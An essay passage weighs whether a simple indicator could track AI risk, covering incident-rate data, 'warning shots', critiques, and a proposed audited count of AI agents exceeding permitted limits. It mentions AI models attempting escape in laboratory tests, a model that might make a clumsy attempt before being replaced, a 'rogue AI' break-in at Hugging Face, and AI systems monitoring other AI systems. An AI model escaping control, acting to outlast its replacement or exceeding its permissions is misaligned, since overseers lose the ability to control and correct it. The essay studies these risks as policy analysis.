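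The real figures look like a more extreme version of the example. Trout and colleagues found that incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while business spending on access to leading AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by about 91%. With a broader set of measures, the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. The researchers warn that they have only three yearly data points, that companies have reasons to hide failures, and that the ratio doesn't show how severe the losses are. Some of the AI use measured by spending may also carry little risk of a newsworthy failure. The lead author works for a company that insures AI systems and would benefit if businesses thought the risk was insurable.

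### Visible response

A rate may show the effect of a remedy. In California, news-based counts of self-driving incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles drifted down, though the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues also found that deepfake incidents dropped after TikTok changed a policy in August 2020, after adjusting for media attention and the availability of the software. But the database recorded hardly any deepfake incidents before 2023, so there were very few to reduce.

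Safeguards that prevent a rare disaster leave no visible trace. If better controls prevented an AI catastrophe, the graph would look as if there had never been any danger. New Zealand had the same problem after its COVID lockdown. An AI indicator can show whether safeguards reduce frequent, minor failures, but not whether they prevent the catastrophe that people most want to avoid.

### Would a warning shot serve instead?

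Many people who work on AI policy expect an event to prompt the action that the graphs can't. They call it a *warning shot*, a failure bad enough to reveal the danger but not so bad that it is too late to act. Chernobyl is the most encouraging precedent. Within five months of the reactor explosion in April 1986, governments had adopted two conventions on notifying and helping each other after nuclear accidents. An international agency with nuclear experts already existed and could draft them. Similarly, governments had already agreed to negotiate a protocol when the ozone hole was discovered.

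*Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, advises against waiting for a warning shot. The website accompanies a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of the most advanced AI. The first argument is that the signs will be ambiguous. AI models had already tried to escape in laboratory tests, but rarely and in contrived situations, and most people were unconcerned. Each slightly more competent attempt would seem familiar. The second argument is that a system capable of defeating humanity would not fail clumsily first, so any clear disaster would come from a weaker one. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. The third argument is that people often respond badly to shocks. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous,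 even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

Some researchers object to the second argument. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model that expects its successor to have different goals might make a clumsy attempt while it still can.

The break-in at Hugging Face partly tests these claims. Most politicians did not shrug, since a bill, a Senate hearing and a White House accord followed within eleven weeks, although not all of them can be attributed to the incident. But the accord was voluntary, and the hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). This is closer to the weak response that the website predicted than to the conventions that followed Chernobyl, though five months is a short time for legislation.

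Even an effective warning shot would not be an indicator, because a single event can't show whether the danger is growing or whether a remedy works. It could still supply the sharp change that a smooth graph lacks, which could help if people had already prepared a remedy.

### Would an AI icon be a good thing?

One objection is that a simple, alarming number would mislead people. Abraham and colleagues expect incident reports to convince the public that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. They describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a story whose headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". Globaia displays estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but cautions that they are informal shorthand and depend heavily on who is asked.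 The history of the hockey stick graph supports this objection, because critics could attack the whole case for warming by attacking one graph.

The opposite risk is false reassurance. A falling incident rate could make AI look safe while the worst possible accident became more likely, just as a falling injury rate made BP's Texas City refinery look safe before the 2005 explosion.

Other critics think that present harms deserve the attention instead. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, known for an influential critique of language models, responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training powerful AI. They argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the public with faked media. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with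 more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them but not less worried about present harms. Research similarly found that worry about climate change held up during the pandemic. But the experiments did not measure effects on news coverage or legislators' time, which are limited even if worry is not.

Matias and Zhang make a related criticism of what the monitoring covers. They want independent reporting on open models and the AI agents the public already uses, instead of a system limited to the leading laboratories. An icon based on a few companies' reports would direct attention to those companies even if most of the harm came from elsewhere.

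These objections apply most strongly to a single score for all AI risk, and less to a narrow measure named for what it counts.

### The least demanding design

Such an indicator could show how often AI agents exceed their permitted limits per million tasks, with one line for each large developer. Developers would report incidents and total tasks under one legal definition. A public body would set a warning line in advance and check the reports against a random sample of the agents' logs. California already collects both incidents and mileage for self-driving cars, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect detailed data on their own systems. People would not first have to agree on how likely extinction is or what to do about it.

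The audit would be the hard part. If agents misbehaved in 100 of every million tasks, an auditor who read 10,000 random logs would expect to find one case. A sample of a million logs would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If the developer had reported 10 of those 100, it would have reported about 10% of cases, the figure missing from the invented example. No staff could read a million logs, so the auditors would need software to screen them. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that companies already rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The measurement would therefore depend partly on the technology it was checking, and people would have to test the screening software by planting known violations in the logs.

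This design would have a single picture, a named cause for each line and, if the audits worked, a trusted measurement. It would change sharply whenever a developer crossed the warning line, and respond visibly when a safeguard reduced common failures. It would still not show a personal harm, because a line about permission limits doesn't connect with anyone's body or daily life. It would also lack an agreed remedy, and it could not show the risk of a disaster that had never happened. It would not cover open models, because people who run a model on their own computers don't have to send anyone the logs.
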